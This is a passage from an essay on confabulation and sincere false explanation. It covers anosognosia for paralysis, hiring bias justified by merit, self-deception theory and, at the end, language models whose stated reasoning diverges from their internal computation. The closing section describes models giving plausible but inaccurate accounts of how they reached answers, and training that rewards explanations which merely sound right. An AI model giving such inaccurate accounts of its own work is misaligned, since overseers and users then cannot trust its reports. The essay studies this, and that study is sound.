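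Between 10% and 18% of patients with weakness on one side have anosognosia soon after a stroke, according to *The neurological implications of metacognition*, a 2026 review. The condition usually fades. *The ABCs of Anosognosia for Hemiplegia* (Caronna, 2011) summarises a study that followed patients with right-hemisphere strokes and found anosognosia in 32% after three days, 18% after a week and 5% after six months.

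### What patients say about the arm

Some patients asked by a doctor to lift their paralysed arm say that they are lifting it, and others give a reason for not doing so. Kennepohl quotes one who replied "I'm not Superman!" and another who, when told to clap, objected that he was not in the theatre. The university lecture notes *Anosognosia for Hemiplegia* list a sore shoulder and never having been very ambidextrous among the reasons patients give. Blakeslee (2005) reports in *Discovering That Denial of Paralysis Is Not Just a Problem* that a patient of the neuroscientist Anna Berti insisted that his left arm was hers. When she pointed out that she had only two hands, he answered that she had three wrists and so should have three hands.

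These patients make two kinds of false claim. "I can move my arm" is about the body, and anyone watching can check it. "I didn't lift it because my shoulder is sore" explains behaviour. The shoulder may really be sore, just as Freya's nightgown really was softer, but the explanation is still false because the arm would not have moved anyway. Most research on sincerity concerns the first kind of claim. A patient who believes she can move her arm needs another explanation for why it stays still, so her excuse is probably sincere too, but researchers have rarely tested the excuses directly.

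Some patients act on their denial. The best evidence that memory patients believed their false memories was also that they acted on them. Patients with anosognosia fall more often than other stroke patients, according to *Updating beliefs beyond the here-and-now* (Kirsch, Mathys and colleagues, 2021). Langer and Bogousslavsky describe a woman who advised her doctor to step aside so that her paralysed leg would not kick him. After repeated confrontation she told the doctor, "Since you say you think I'm paralyzed I believe I am." When asked soon afterwards whether she believed it, she said no. She sounds more as if she was being polite when she admitted the paralysis than when she denied it.

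But other patients deny the paralysis and stay in bed, and some admit it and then try to walk. In *Motor awareness in anosognosia for hemiplegia*, Jenkinson and Fotopoulou give both as examples of how patients' actions can contradict what they say.

### Four explanations

From the 1950s, Edwin Weinstein and Robert Kahn argued that patients unconsciously deny a disability that would be too distressing to face. According to *Case report of anosognosia for hemiplegia*, they asked relatives what the patients had been like before the stroke and found that patients with anosognosia had relied on denial more than others had. The finding is suggestive, but relatives who have just watched someone deny a paralysed arm may remember earlier denials more readily.

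In *Possible mechanisms of anosognosia* (1998), the neurologists Kenneth Heilman, Anna Barrett and John Adair pointed out two facts that psychological denial cannot explain. Anosognosia is much more common after damage to the right hemisphere than the left, though paralysis of the right side is at least as distressing. Some patients also deny one disability while admitting another equally serious one.

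The first fact is less secure than it once seemed. Langer and Bogousslavsky cite rates of 28% to 85% after right-hemisphere strokes and 0% to 17% after left-hemisphere ones. But doctors diagnose anosognosia by asking questions, and left-hemisphere strokes often damage language, so doctors have probably missed cases among these patients. The second fact has held up better. *Phenomenology and neural correlates of implicit and emergent motor awareness* (Moro, Pernigo and colleagues, 2011) reports on 12 patients, in a study described below. Three were less aware of the paralysis in their arm than in their leg, and five were less aware of it in their leg. It is hard to see why a frightened person would acknowledge paralysis in one limb and not the other.

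Another explanation combines loss of sensation with neglect, a failure to notice things on one side of space, usually the left. On this view, a patient who can't feel her paralysed arm and rarely looks at it has to work out that it is paralysed, and the stroke may have left her too confused to do so. This helps explain why anosognosia mostly follows damage to the right hemisphere, since neglect does too. But it does not explain every case. In 2005 Berti and her co-workers studied 30 stroke patients who were paralysed on the left. Seventeen had both neglect and anosognosia, but 12 had neglect and knew they were paralysed, and one denied the paralysis without having neglect.

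Most recent experiments have tested a third idea, that the fault lies in how the brain monitors movement. When someone decides to raise an arm, the motor system sends a command to the muscles and uses a copy of it to predict what the movement will feel like. A comparator then checks this prediction against the signals from the arm. The feeling of having moved seems to depend mainly on the prediction, so a person who gets no error signal will feel that she has moved.

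Heilman thought that patients never form the intention to move, so they make no prediction and the comparator has no mismatch to detect. The neuroscientists Chris Frith, Sarah-Jayne Blakemore and Daniel Wolpert argued instead that patients do intend and predict the movement but don't register that it has failed, perhaps because they lack the sensory information. Berti agreed that patients intend to move but thought the problem was damage to the comparator itself. Jenkinson and Fotopoulou point out that Heilman's version has trouble explaining why patients say they have moved, since someone who never tried to move should have nothing to report.

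The brain scans of Berti's 30 patients fit her account. In those with anosognosia, the damage tended to include premotor areas, which help to plan and monitor movement, and the insula, which contributes to feelings about the body. The supplementary motor area, which helps to prepare movements, was often intact. Berti told Blakeslee that denial was therefore a neurological condition and not a reaction to bad news. The scans are good evidence that damage in certain places makes anosognosia more likely, but they don't rule out such a reaction. The damage could weaken whatever normally stops people from believing what they wish were true when the evidence is against it.

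Kirsch and her colleagues propose a fourth explanation, in which patients notice that they have failed but don't change their general belief about what they can do. They asked 11 patients with anosognosia and 15 who knew about their paralysis to rate, from 0 to 10, how well they could do a two-handed task, such as putting on gloves. The patients tried the task for up to a minute, rated the attempt, and then rated their ability again. They did this once with the object on their left and once with a different object on their right.

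None of the patients could do the tasks. Before trying, those with anosognosia gave themselves much higher ratings than the others did, but afterwards most of them recognised that they had failed. When the object had been on the right, most kept their next rating close to what they had just seen. When it had been on the left, where neglect is worst, most raised it again at once. Kirsch and colleagues modelled this with a formula in which neglect reduces the weight of new evidence:

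new rating = old rating + (rating of the attempt − old rating) / (1 + neglect)

Suppose a patient expects to score 8 and rates her attempt at 1. With a neglect score of 0 she would lower her expectation to 1, but with a score of 3 she would lower it only to 6.25. For objects on the left, this formula matched the patients' ratings better than one based on how confident they said they were. The study was small, with one task on each side, and the difference between the sides was only just significant. Still, the formula fits what clinicians often see. A patient admits that she couldn't put on the gloves and a moment later says that she could, and she may well believe each statement when she makes it.

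### A larger prize for a task that needs two hands

In *Anosognosia in parietal lobe syndrome* (1995), the neuroscientist V. S. Ramachandran tested whether patients secretly knew they were paralysed. He let them choose between a two-handed task and a one-handed one. The lecture notes give the examples of tying a shoe for perhaps $5 and stacking blocks for perhaps $2. A patient who knew she was paralysed should have chosen the one-handed task, since she could not win the larger prize.

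The patients chose the two-handed task on 17 of 18 trials. They failed repeatedly without getting frustrated or changing their choice. Other patients with right-hemisphere strokes, who had neglect but not anosognosia, chose the one-handed task.

This is better evidence than an interview because patients lose something by keeping up the denial. A patient hiding her paralysis could have stacked the blocks and said she preferred them. Picking the shoe meant failing in front of the experimenter, which would have undermined any attempt to look healthy. But there were only 18 trials, and the prizes were small.

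Ramachandran concluded that patients have no tacit knowledge of their paralysis, but the same paper contains evidence that one patient did. He poured cold water into the left ear of a patient called BM, which stimulates the balance system and can briefly relieve anosognosia. She then said that she had been paralysed continuously for several days. She could hardly have known how long the paralysis had lasted if she had only just discovered it, so some record of it must have built up while she was denying it. According to the lecture notes, eight hours later she claimed to have said that she was not paralysed. The record evidently didn't affect what she said during her denials, and the other patients' choices suggest that any such record didn't affect their decisions either.

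### Drawing circles with a paralysed hand

When people draw straight lines with one hand and circles with the other, the lines bulge into ovals because the plan for one hand interferes with the plan for the other. In *'Moving' a paralysed hand*, Garbarini, Rabuffetti and colleagues used this effect to test whether patients who say they are moving a paralysed hand are really trying to move it. If they are, the lines drawn by the good hand should bulge.

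The researchers tested three patients with anosognosia, five who were equally paralysed but knew it, and ten healthy people. They also tested two patients with motor neglect, who can move the left hand but tend not to use it. Everyone wore a blindfold and drew vertical lines with the right hand. In one condition they did only this. In another they were also told to draw circles with the left hand, and in the third they only imagined the left hand drawing circles while they drew the lines. Each condition had six 12-second trials, and a tablet recorded how far the right hand strayed from a straight line.

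All three patients with anosognosia drew significantly more oval lines with the right hand when told to draw circles with the left at the same time, and the lines were distorted about as much as in healthy people. None of the patients who knew they were paralysed showed this effect, and neither did those with motor neglect. Imagining the circles had no significant effect on anyone. After each two-handed trial, the paralysed patients rated each hand's performance from 0 to 4, and those with anosognosia gave the motionless left hand a 3 or a 4.

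A patient who was only pretending is very unlikely to have known that her lines ought to bulge and to have made them bulge by the right amount while blindfolded. In a related experiment, Pia and co-workers (2013) studied the timing of one anosognosic patient's reaching movements. Healthy people who reach for an easy target slow down if the other hand is reaching for a difficult one, and this patient's good hand slowed down in the same way although the other hand never moved. Six patients who knew they were paralysed did not slow down.

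These results count against Heilman's theory, at least for these four patients, because they evidently did intend to move. An earlier study of muscle activity had seemed to support him. When Gold, Heilman and others asked a patient to squeeze with his weak hand, his chest muscles did not contract, as they would have if he had been trying. But he could still squeeze a little, so Berti and others doubted whether he had anosognosia for complete paralysis. Berti later found that the neck muscles of a fully paralysed patient did contract.

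The drawing experiment measures trying rather than belief, and a person can try to do something she expects to fail at. But the aware patients were also told to draw circles and showed no sign of trying, probably because they had learned that it was useless. The simplest explanation for why the others kept trying is that they thought it would work. Together with the ratings they gave, this makes a strong case that these three patients were sincere, though three is a small number for a condition that varies so much. All three also approached everyday two-handed tasks as if both hands worked, so the results may not apply to patients who behave as if they know they are paralysed.

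### Patients who deny the paralysis and allow for it

Fotopoulou, Pernigo and colleagues (2010), in *Implicit awareness in anosognosia for hemiplegia*, used reaction times to look for signs that patients were implicitly aware of their paralysis. They tested 14 patients paralysed on the left side by right-hemisphere strokes, seven of whom had anosognosia. The patients heard short sentences with the last word missing and had to finish them with a word that did not fit, which meant suppressing the obvious one. Some sentences were about disabilities like their own, some about other unpleasant things, and some were neutral. The patients also rated how far each sentence applied to them.

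Compared with the aware patients, those with anosognosia responded more slowly to the sentences about disability than to the other unpleasant ones, yet they said these sentences had nothing to do with them. Six of the seven showed the effect individually. In a statement from King's College London, Fotopoulou suggested that damage to the front of the insula keeps patients from combining such memories and the emotions attached to them into a stable awareness of themselves.

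The delay shows that disability was an emotionally charged subject for these patients, but not necessarily that any part of them had registered "I am paralysed". Doctors and relatives had presumably been telling them so for days, which could itself explain the delay. Someone whom everybody wrongly accuses of theft might also hesitate over sentences about stealing.

What patients do with their hands is harder to explain away. Cocchini, Beschin and colleagues (2010) compared what 30 patients with right-hemisphere damage said about their motor abilities with how they approached tasks that people normally do with two hands. They found that explicit and implicit awareness could each occur without the other. Moro and colleagues then measured both in a single task.

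Researchers asked 12 patients with anosognosia to pick up a large object, such as a tea-tray with six glasses on it, and hold it level. Each patient first said that she would use two hands, and the examiner showed her how. Someone with two working hands would put the right one at the right-hand end, while someone with only one would have to grasp the object near the middle. The researchers recorded where the right hand went, with 0% for the far right end and 50% for the centre, and treated an average above 25% as implicit awareness of the paralysis.

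Five of the 12 passed that mark. They had just said they would use both hands, but they reached for a place that made sense only for one. Two others put their hand at the extreme right end every time. The remaining five moved towards the middle only for long objects, if at all. Moro and colleagues thought this might be because long objects drew their attention to the left. Five patients who had neglect but knew about their paralysis all grasped near the centre, averaging between 43% and 50%, so neglect does not explain why others reached for the end.

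Who counts as implicitly aware depends on the cut-off. One patient, who averaged 25.2%, only just qualified, and most of the five reached a point about halfway between the end and the centre. They had also been living with one working arm for between 43 and 177 days, long enough to form a habit. But someone who habitually grasps things in the middle has in one way registered the paralysis, even without thinking about it.

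In a second task, the same 12 patients tried five two-handed actions, including clapping and dealing cards, and judged their ability before, during and after each one. They scored 3 if they recognised the problem before starting, 2 if they noticed it during the attempt, 1 if they admitted it after failing, and 0 if they never did. Moro and colleagues call this emergent awareness and found it in three patients. That number means little by itself, because they set the threshold at the top quarter of the group's own scores, where three of 12 people would be expected to fall. The finding that all 12 admitted a problem with at least one action is more informative.

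The patients who did well on one task tended to do badly on the other, with a correlation of −.68. Four of them show that one kind of awareness is a poor predictor of another.

| Patient | Denial in interview (0 to 23) | Average grasp (50% is the centre) | Recognising problems when acting (0 to 15) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FG | 16 | 40% | 4 |
| AG | 18 | 0% | 14 |
| TD | 4 | 29% | 3 |
| PS | 1 | 9% | 6 |

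AG denied the paralysis in the interview and reached for every object as if both hands worked, but almost always recognised the difficulty before trying to clap, deal cards or cut paper. PS hardly denied the paralysis in the interview, but before reaching for each object he said he would use two hands, and he acted accordingly.

### Neither knowing nor not knowing

These measures give conflicting results, which suggests that the question "Does she know that she is paralysed?" has no single answer. A patient may say that her arm works and still allow for the paralysis when she reaches for a tray, or admit that she has failed and then predict success. BM seems to have stored a memory of several days of paralysis that she could report only after someone poured cold water into her ear.

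None of this makes the denial a lie, because information can guide a person's hand without being available to them when they decide what to say. Skilled typists similarly hit the right keys, but many make mistakes when asked to draw the keyboard from memory, and nobody would accuse them of hiding where the letters are. When FG says he will use both hands and then reaches for the middle of the tray, his movement may be guided by information he could not have told the examiner.

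The implicit awareness found in the grasping task is compatible with honest denial, but it isn't evidence for it. A person who knew he was paralysed but was too proud to say so would also promise to use two hands and then use one. So would the healthy people who noticed a swapped photograph and said nothing, if they were in his place. Evidence of honesty has to come from tests like the drawing experiment. Garbarini and colleagues suggested using it with patients who show implicit awareness, since none of their three patients did. If such a patient's lines also bulged, she would be sincerely trying to move a hand whose paralysis already affected how she picked things up.

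Reviews from 2025 and 2026 mostly accept that patients can be aware of their paralysis in one way and not in another. *Systematic Review of the Treatment of Anosognosia for Hemiplegia in Stroke* (2025) suggests that therapists should plan around the mismatch between what patients say and what they do. A patient who takes her paralysis into account when she acts may need different help from one who first has to see herself fail at a task.

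### Is it self-deception?

A patient who has registered the truth but denies it and believes the denial sounds much like a self-deceiver. Van Leeuwen's condition requires some awareness of the contrary evidence. BM seems to meet it, and perhaps so do the patients who grasped near the middle. The patients who showed no sign of awareness on any test do not obviously meet it.

Self-deception also needs a motive, and paralysis provides one. Some patients who deny their own paralysis recognise it in another person, and some can say what a doctor in their condition would be unable to do. Ramachandran was struck by how closely patients' excuses resembled Freud's defence mechanisms, such as rationalisation, although he attributed the excuses to the right hemisphere's failure to check the left hemisphere's account.

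But the denial often doesn't fit a motive of self-protection. When Moro and her co-workers asked 11 of the patients what they and another paralysed patient could do, seven made mistakes about both, though denying someone else's paralysis wouldn't protect them. Jenkinson and Fotopoulou describe how doctors have also produced anosognosia temporarily by injecting a barbiturate into an artery to the brain before epilepsy surgery. Three of four such patients became more aware of the paralysis when they tried to move, and the fourth did so after also seeing the result. If they had been defending themselves against the truth, failing to move should have strengthened their denial.

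It is also unclear whether the denial makes anyone feel better. Moro's anosognosic patients scored no lower than the aware ones on a depression questionnaire. The two groups in Kirsch's study didn't differ significantly in depression or anxiety either, though fewer than half the patients had completed those measures.

*The affective modulation of motor awareness in anosognosia for hemiplegia* (Besharati, Forkel and colleagues, 2014) is the most direct test of whether patients deny their paralysis to keep distress away. If they do, making them feel worse should strengthen the denial. The researchers induced positive or negative emotions in 11 patients with anosognosia and 10 who knew they were paralysed, and measured whether their awareness changed. After the negative emotion, the anosognosic patients instead became more aware of their paralysis, while the positive emotion made no such difference.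 Besharati and colleagues think that damage to the insula and nearby structures weakens the emotional signals that normally mark new facts about the body as important, so patients rely on what was true before the stroke.

This counts against a simple protective motive, but it also means that emotion is relevant. In some patients, a wish to be well may help sustain the old belief once brain damage has weakened the evidence against it. We can call that self-deception, but the patient still isn't lying. The label does change why she might be excused. Unlike Freya, a patient like BM had the information somewhere, and she is excused because the stroke had damaged her ability to use it.

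## Hiring decisions: biased choices explained by merit

The shoppers gained almost nothing by saying that they had chosen their stockings for quality. A manager has much more to gain when she rejects a well-qualified woman and says that the man she hired had more relevant experience. The manager gets the colleague she prefers and still looks fair, perhaps even to herself.

In *Casuistry and Social Category Bias*, Norton, Vandello and Darley (2004) studied explanations like this in six experiments on hiring and college admissions. Casuistry is clever reasoning in defence of a questionable act, and here it meant exaggerating the value of whatever qualifications the preferred candidate had. They argued that it lets people judge by gender or race while appearing unbiased "to both others and themselves". The experiments show more about how people appeared to others than to themselves.

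### Whichever qualification the man had

In one experiment, participants played the manager of a construction company filling a senior post. They ranked five candidates on paper and wrote down what had mattered most in their decision. Two candidates stood out, one with more education and the other with more experience. Some participants saw only the candidates' initials. The rest saw names that identified one of the two as a man and the other as a woman, and the researchers varied which of them had more education.

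| | Initials only | Man had more education | Woman had more education |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred the more educated candidate | 76% | 75% | 43% |
| Ranked education above experience | 48% | 50% | 22% |

The files were otherwise the same, so the names must have made the difference. When the more educated candidate was a woman, participants were less likely to prefer her and less likely to say that education mattered. The first two columns are nearly identical, possibly because participants who saw only initials assumed both candidates for a construction job were men.

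As in the stocking study, nobody can tell which participants gave a false explanation. When participants saw only the candidates' initials, 52% did not rank education above experience, compared with 78% when the more educated candidate was a woman. About two-thirds of that 78% would therefore probably have given the same answer without knowing anyone's gender. Even among participants who saw only initials, the reasons fitted the choices rather loosely, since at least 28% preferred the more educated candidate without ranking education above experience.

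The remaining third may have been right about what they had been thinking. A participant might have felt drawn to the man, decided that construction managers need experience above all, and chosen him on that basis. His greater experience would then be the consideration she used, just as quality may have been for some of the shoppers. Her mistake would be to think that she would have chosen the woman if the woman had been the more experienced candidate. The explanation misleads mainly because it implies that gender made no difference.

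In 2005 the psychologists Eric Luis Uhlmann and Geoffrey Cohen looked more closely at how people's criteria change. Participants assessed a male and a female finalist for police chief. One was well educated and the other was streetwise, and again the researchers varied which was which. Participants favoured the man either way. On an 11-point scale, they rated the importance of education at 8.27 when he had it and 7.07 when he didn't. They even rated being family-oriented and having children as more important when the man had those qualities, although that difference was only just significant.

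The candidates' gender did not affect how participants saw their abilities, but it did affect which abilities they thought the job required. Participants saw a streetwise woman as just as streetwise as a man with the same file, but considered being streetwise less important when the candidate was a woman. Bortolotti's Sylvia, by contrast, saw the stockings she chose as brighter than the others.

Sometimes the favoured group is the one with less power. When Norton and colleagues asked Princeton students to choose between a Black and a White college applicant with the same overall test score, the students tended to pick the Black applicant. They justified this by giving more weight to grades or to the number of advanced courses, depending on which favoured him. The preference for men may also have changed. The police-chief experiments used small samples and are more than 20 years old. Unsafe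 Science's *Scientific Rigor versus Rigor Posturing* reports that close replications of a different study, which found bias against women in science hiring in 2012, found bias against men. If the preference has changed, different candidates would lose out, but employers could still justify their choices by adjusting their criteria.

### Did participants believe their own reasons?

Participants in these experiments knew that other people disapprove of sexism and racism. Someone who consciously wanted a man to run a building site would have had good reason to write "experience" instead. Psychologists call this problem social desirability, the tendency to give answers that make a good impression. It is much more serious here than in the stocking study, where the true explanation would have sounded slightly silly at worst.

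In *Mixed Motives and Racial Bias*, Norton, Sommers and colleagues (2006) tried to remove participants' need to justify a choice. They said they were studying which criteria mattered most in college admissions. Participants looked at two sample applications and then ranked eight criteria, without choosing between the applicants. One applicant had a grade average of 4.0 and six advanced courses, while the other had 3.6 and nine. When the Black applicant had the better grades, 77% of participants ranked grades above the number of advanced courses, compared with 63% when the White applicant had the better grades.

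Nobody in this experiment had made a choice that needed defending, so the researchers concluded that such justifications are not simply strategic or invented afterwards. That is reasonable, but participants could still have deliberately favoured the criteria that would help one group. Another experiment in the same paper found that people's level of prejudice predicted both whom they chose and how they justified the choice, but this would be true whether or not they realised that prejudice had influenced them.

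Payne and Cameron (2015), in *Divided Minds, Divided Morals*, note that people remembered their criteria less well when they had made decisions through casuistry. They take this as a sign that a public justification can also affect what a person privately thinks. Someone using a pretext would want to remember it in case anyone asked again. But people might also forget a reason because it never mattered to them, so the result isn't clear evidence of honesty.

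Uhlmann and Cohen found that the participants who shifted their criteria to favour men also considered themselves more objective. This too could have been an attempt to look good. In a follow-up published in 2007, however, the researchers first made some participants feel objective, and those participants relied more on their sexist beliefs. This makes sense if people discriminate without realising it, since someone who trusts her objectivity has little reason to check her judgment. But there is evidence that people express prejudice more freely once they feel safe or justified, so some of these participants may have known they were discriminating.

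In another experiment, Uhlmann and Cohen had participants commit to hiring criteria before learning the applicants' gender, and the discrimination disappeared. This is good evidence that shifting the criteria helps produce the bias and doesn't just cover it up afterwards. It doesn't show whether people who shift their criteria are sincere, because committing in advance would keep an honest person from talking herself into valuing experience more, and would also take away a dishonest person's excuse.

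Later research on a different subject raises doubts about whether people shift their standards because they want a particular result. In 2011 Bastardi, Uhlmann and Ross studied people who thought home care was better for children but planned to use day care. These people favoured whichever research method produced results supporting day care. A much larger study by Ebersole in 2019 also found that people judged research methods by their results, unless they had said which method was better before seeing them. But their judgments followed what they already believed about child care rather than what they hoped was true.

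The same could be true of the police-chief experiments. Participants may have favoured the man because they expected a police chief to be a man, without caring who got the job. Their explanation would still protect them from criticism, but that would not be why they believed it. To show that people believe such explanations because they benefit from them, researchers would have to vary what people stand to gain and see whether their beliefs change.

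### When an excuse is available

People seem to act on disreputable preferences mainly when they have a respectable explanation available. Mind Hacks' *I only read it for the articles* (2009) describes an experiment in which people could watch a film in a room where someone in a wheelchair was sitting, or in the room next door. They chose the room with the wheelchair user when both rooms showed the same film, but went next door when the films differed. They could then say, and perhaps believe, that they had wanted to see the other film.

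*Choosing for the Right Reasons* (2023) models this behaviour mathematically as a choice between acceptable justifications. In one example, a person would rather not donate but wants his attitude to risk to justify what he does. He can give nothing, make a donation that suits a cautious person, or make one that suits someone who likes risk. With both donations available, neither attitude to risk justifies giving nothing, so he may donate after all. The model can predict his choice without specifying whether he wants to convince other people or himself, so evidence that people take advantage of excuses doesn't show that they know they are doing it.

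Mind Hacks also describes a study by Zoë Chance and Michael Norton in which male students chose between two sports magazines, one of which was a swimsuit issue. One magazine had more articles and the other covered more sports. Students said they valued articles when the swimsuit issue had more articles, and wider coverage when it covered more sports. Norton reported that participants often reacted with disbelief when he told them they had acted for reasons other than the ones they gave.

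A reader commented on the post that some of the students must have chosen their magazine for the reason they gave, and that nobody knows which ones. Those students would be right not to believe Norton. A student who had knowingly chosen the magazine for the swimsuits might also act surprised to avoid embarrassment. We would therefore expect disbelief from students who had confabulated, students who were telling the truth, and students who were hiding it.

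The evidence for sincerity is therefore weaker than it was for P.S., whose surgery had cut off the speaking hemisphere from the information it needed. Nothing comparable prevents an employer from noticing that she prefers men. Some participants probably did believe their explanations, especially since many criteria are vague enough that an honest person could change her mind about them. But the experiments don't show how many did, and it would be unwise to assume that nearly all did.

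### Believing a story in order to sell it

If a false explanation is useful, it may be even more useful to someone who believes it. Von Hippel and Trivers (2011), in *The evolution and psychology of self-deception*, argue that people evolved to deceive themselves because this helps them deceive others. A liar may give herself away by seeming nervous, and has to keep both the truth and the false story in mind. Someone who believes the story avoids both problems, and may also be punished less if others discover the truth, because she can honestly say she made a mistake.

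On this theory, people can mislead themselves without first consciously accepting the truth. They may search less thoroughly for unwelcome information, or forget it more easily. A manager who looks closely at the man's years of experience and only glances at the woman's degrees could become convinced that he was the better candidate. The manager would then defend the choice more persuasively than if she had to pretend.

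The theory predicts that people will deceive themselves more when they have someone to persuade, and that doing so will make them more persuasive. Peter Schwardmann and Joël van der Weele tested both predictions in experiments published in 2019. After participants completed a demanding mental task, the researchers told half of them that they could earn money by convincing others, face to face, that they had done well. Asked privately before those meetings, this half were more overconfident than the others. The researchers also gave participants imprecise feedback that raised or lowered their confidence for reasons partly unrelated to how well they had done, and those whose confidence it raised were more persuasive.

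Schwardmann and van der Weele later worked with Egon Tripodi to study international debating competitions, where speakers argue for a side chosen at random. Even before the debate began, the speakers' factual beliefs and attitudes had shifted towards the side they had to defend. The researchers used financial incentives when measuring these beliefs, which gave the debaters a reason not to exaggerate. Because the sides were random, the debaters' existing opinions can't explain the shift.

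Unlike the hiring studies, these experiments vary what people stand to gain, and they show that private beliefs change with it. They don't show that biased employers adjust their beliefs this way, or that the tendency evolved to deceive others. But they make it hard to deny that a sincere belief can be a response to self-interest.

Several commentaries published with the theory questioned its evolutionary claim. Egan (2011), in *Self-deception is adaptive in itself*, argued that self-deception brings considerable benefits to the individual and may have evolved for those benefits, rather than to help people deceive others. According to another commentary, most of the original evidence concerned effects within one person, because few studies had examined whether self-deception helps to fool anyone else. The later experiments partly answer that complaint, but Egan's explanation remains possible.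 The dispute hardly matters for the hiring case, because the rejected candidate loses the job whether a manager's belief in her own fairness could serve her by reassuring her or by convincing her colleagues.

In *Protesting too much*, McKay, Mijović-Prelec and Prelec object that von Hippel and Trivers ignore the moral discomfort of deceiving people and whether self-deceptive statements are credible. Their alternative is self-signalling, in which people say or do things partly to give themselves evidence of what they are like. This could explain why some self-deceivers repeat their claims almost ritually, and why what they say often seems to differ from what they really think. A manager who keeps insisting that she only looks at merit may be trying to convince herself and only half succeeding, so it would be too simple to call her either sincere or lying.

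Fridland (2011) argues in *Reviewing the logic of self-deception* that calling motivated beliefs and their social benefits "self-deception" creates logical difficulties. We can avoid them in the hiring case by saying only that a person's interests influenced her beliefs, without deciding whether one part of her deceived another.

### Sincere explanations that serve the speaker

A person can sincerely believe her explanation when she gives it and still have come to believe it because it suited her. The explanation is then self-serving, since she would have believed something else if that had been more convenient. Freya's explanation is sincere, and nothing suggests that she cited softness rather than position because it benefited her. A manager who gradually convinces herself that experience matters most may be just as sincere, but her mistakes are likely to favour the people she prefers.

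Nisbett and Wilson's theory, that people explain themselves by picking a plausible cause, doesn't by itself predict that they will explain biased hiring decisions by merit. Several reasons for a decision may be equally plausible, and a manager's interests or expectations can influence which one she picks. Other people's reactions might add to the effect, because a manager who gives an embarrassing reason will face questions, while one who cites experience usually won't. Over time she could learn to think of her decisions in terms that nobody challenges. Researchers have not tested that last step in these experiments, but she could do it without intending to deceive anyone.

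Errors of this kind don't cancel out. In a hundred decisions like those in the construction experiment, a woman with more education would be ranked first about 33 fewer times than the same candidate identified only by initials. The harm to her is the same whether the people who passed her over lied about their reasons or believed them. Sincerity may even make matters worse, since a manager who sees no problem won't try to correct it.

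Leaving the reason unstated can also do harm. Payne and Cameron describe a 2007 experiment by Salvatore and Shelton in which people read about a personnel officer's hiring decisions and then took a concentration test. Black participants did worst when the officer had chosen a less qualified candidate from his own group without saying why, while White participants did worst when he had openly given race as the reason.

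### Responsibility for reasons one did not know about

Some philosophers think that people are answerable only for attitudes that are truly their own, but disagree about which ones those are. As Payne and Cameron describe the debate, Harry Frankfurt holds that a person's true self consists of the attitudes she endorses on reflection, while Angela Smith holds that spontaneous and unintended attitudes can reveal more about her. A manager who sincerely rejects sexism could say, following Frankfurt, that her bias doesn't represent her. On Smith's view, if she repeatedly finds men's qualifications more impressive, that may reveal something important about what she values.

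Psychologists have had a similar argument about implicit bias, meaning automatic associations that a person may not endorse. Arkes and Tetlock argued that it shouldn't count as prejudice, because anyone familiar with a culture's norms and statistics would have the same associations. Payne and Cameron report two replies. One is that it doesn't matter whether a person endorses an attitude if it leads her to treat people unjustly. The other is that even a statistically accurate stereotype can be wrong to act on, because the mistakes usually harm someone other than the person who makes them.

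These arguments are about responsibility for the bias, whereas responsibility for the false explanation depends more on whether the speaker could have discovered it was false. Bortolotti's view that confabulators usually couldn't have known better seems right for Freya, and for a manager who has never had reason to doubt her judgment. It is less convincing for someone who knows that criteria tend to shift, since she could set hers before reading the applications.

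Giving a reason, even a false one, can also make it easier to hold someone to account. Cognition and Culture's *I read Playboy for the articles* argues that people who justify their failures at least acknowledge a standard and let others question them, and that someone may give up a decision because it would be too hard to justify. If a manager says she always puts experience first, her colleagues can check that against her previous appointments. If those show that she valued experience only when men had it, she can still say she didn't realise, but she can't use that excuse for the next appointment once her colleagues have shown her the pattern.

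## Language models: stated reasons that do not match the computation

Researchers can't directly observe a candidate's gender influencing a manager's decision, but they can get much closer to observing such an influence in a language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as Claude and ChatGPT. They can record the numbers it computes, alter some of them and run it again, or ask it the same question hundreds of times with one detail changed. It is therefore easier to prove that stated reasons differ from actual causes in a model than in most people. Sincerity is harder to establish, because it isn't clear that a model believes anything. Verbs such as "admit" and "accept" are convenient for describing the text a model produces, but using them doesn't settle whether it has beliefs.

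### Answers, written reasoning and later explanations

A language model is a large neural network trained on huge amounts of text to predict what comes next. It takes in the text so far, passes it through many layers of calculation, and produces a probability for each possible next word or part of a word. The system picks one, adds it to the text, and repeats. Researchers call the numbers computed inside the layers "activations".

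Many models now write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. Each new word depends on the words before it, so this text can help the model reach its answer, much as a subtotal helps someone add up a bill. But the model's layers also carry out calculations that never appear in the text, and the written steps need not include everything that influenced the answer.

When a user asks a language model why it gave an answer, the model produces the explanation as it does all its text, by continuing the conversation. It can draw on the transcript and on what it has learned about how people explain such answers. Developers also train models on people's ratings of their replies, and a rater who can't see the computation behind an answer may well rate an explanation highly because it sounds right.

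Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes how the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 without writing out any steps. The model ran two calculations in parallel, one estimating the total and the other working out its last digit, and combined them to get 95. When asked how it had found the answer, it described the method taught in school, in which you carry the 1.

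Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain sums from explanations people had written, but had to learn to do them "in its head" without such explanations. Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers supposedly did something similar when they explained their own choice using a common belief about why people choose stockings. An outsider who knew only that something had added 36 and 59 would also have guessed the schoolbook method, so the explanation doesn't show that the model knew how it had done the sum.

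Tracing captures only a fraction of the model's computation, and even for a prompt of a few dozen words, that fraction takes hours to interpret. The question "how did you do it?" was also ambiguous. The model may have treated it as a question about how one does such sums, much as Bortolotti's Swati took "why" as a request to justify her choice. Nothing suggests concealment, since there is no obvious reason to hide a method of addition. But Anthropic did not test whether the model could have reported the two calculations if asked differently.

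*Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves* argues that the explanations language models give of their own output are not really explanations, because they do not accurately reflect the process that produced it. It proposes calling them "exoplanations", to stress that they come from outside that process. That claim is fair for the addition example, but too sweeping as a general rule. When Claude needed the square root of 0.64 to solve a problem, its written reasoning included the square root of 64, and Anthropic found that step inside the model too.

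### What researchers mean by "confabulation" in a model

Much of the writing on AI, including Anthropic's, uses "confabulation" for invented facts, which have little to do with the model's own reasons. In the Claude model Anthropic studied, a circuit that leads the model to decline questions is on by default, and recognising a name switches it off. If the model recognises a name but has no other information about the person, it may produce a plausible falsehood. The researchers caused this deliberately by activating the features for a known answer, which led the model to state quite consistently that Michael Batkin, whom it had no information about, plays chess. This resembles Hirstein's theory of confabulation in patients, in which one system produces a bad answer and another fails to stop it.

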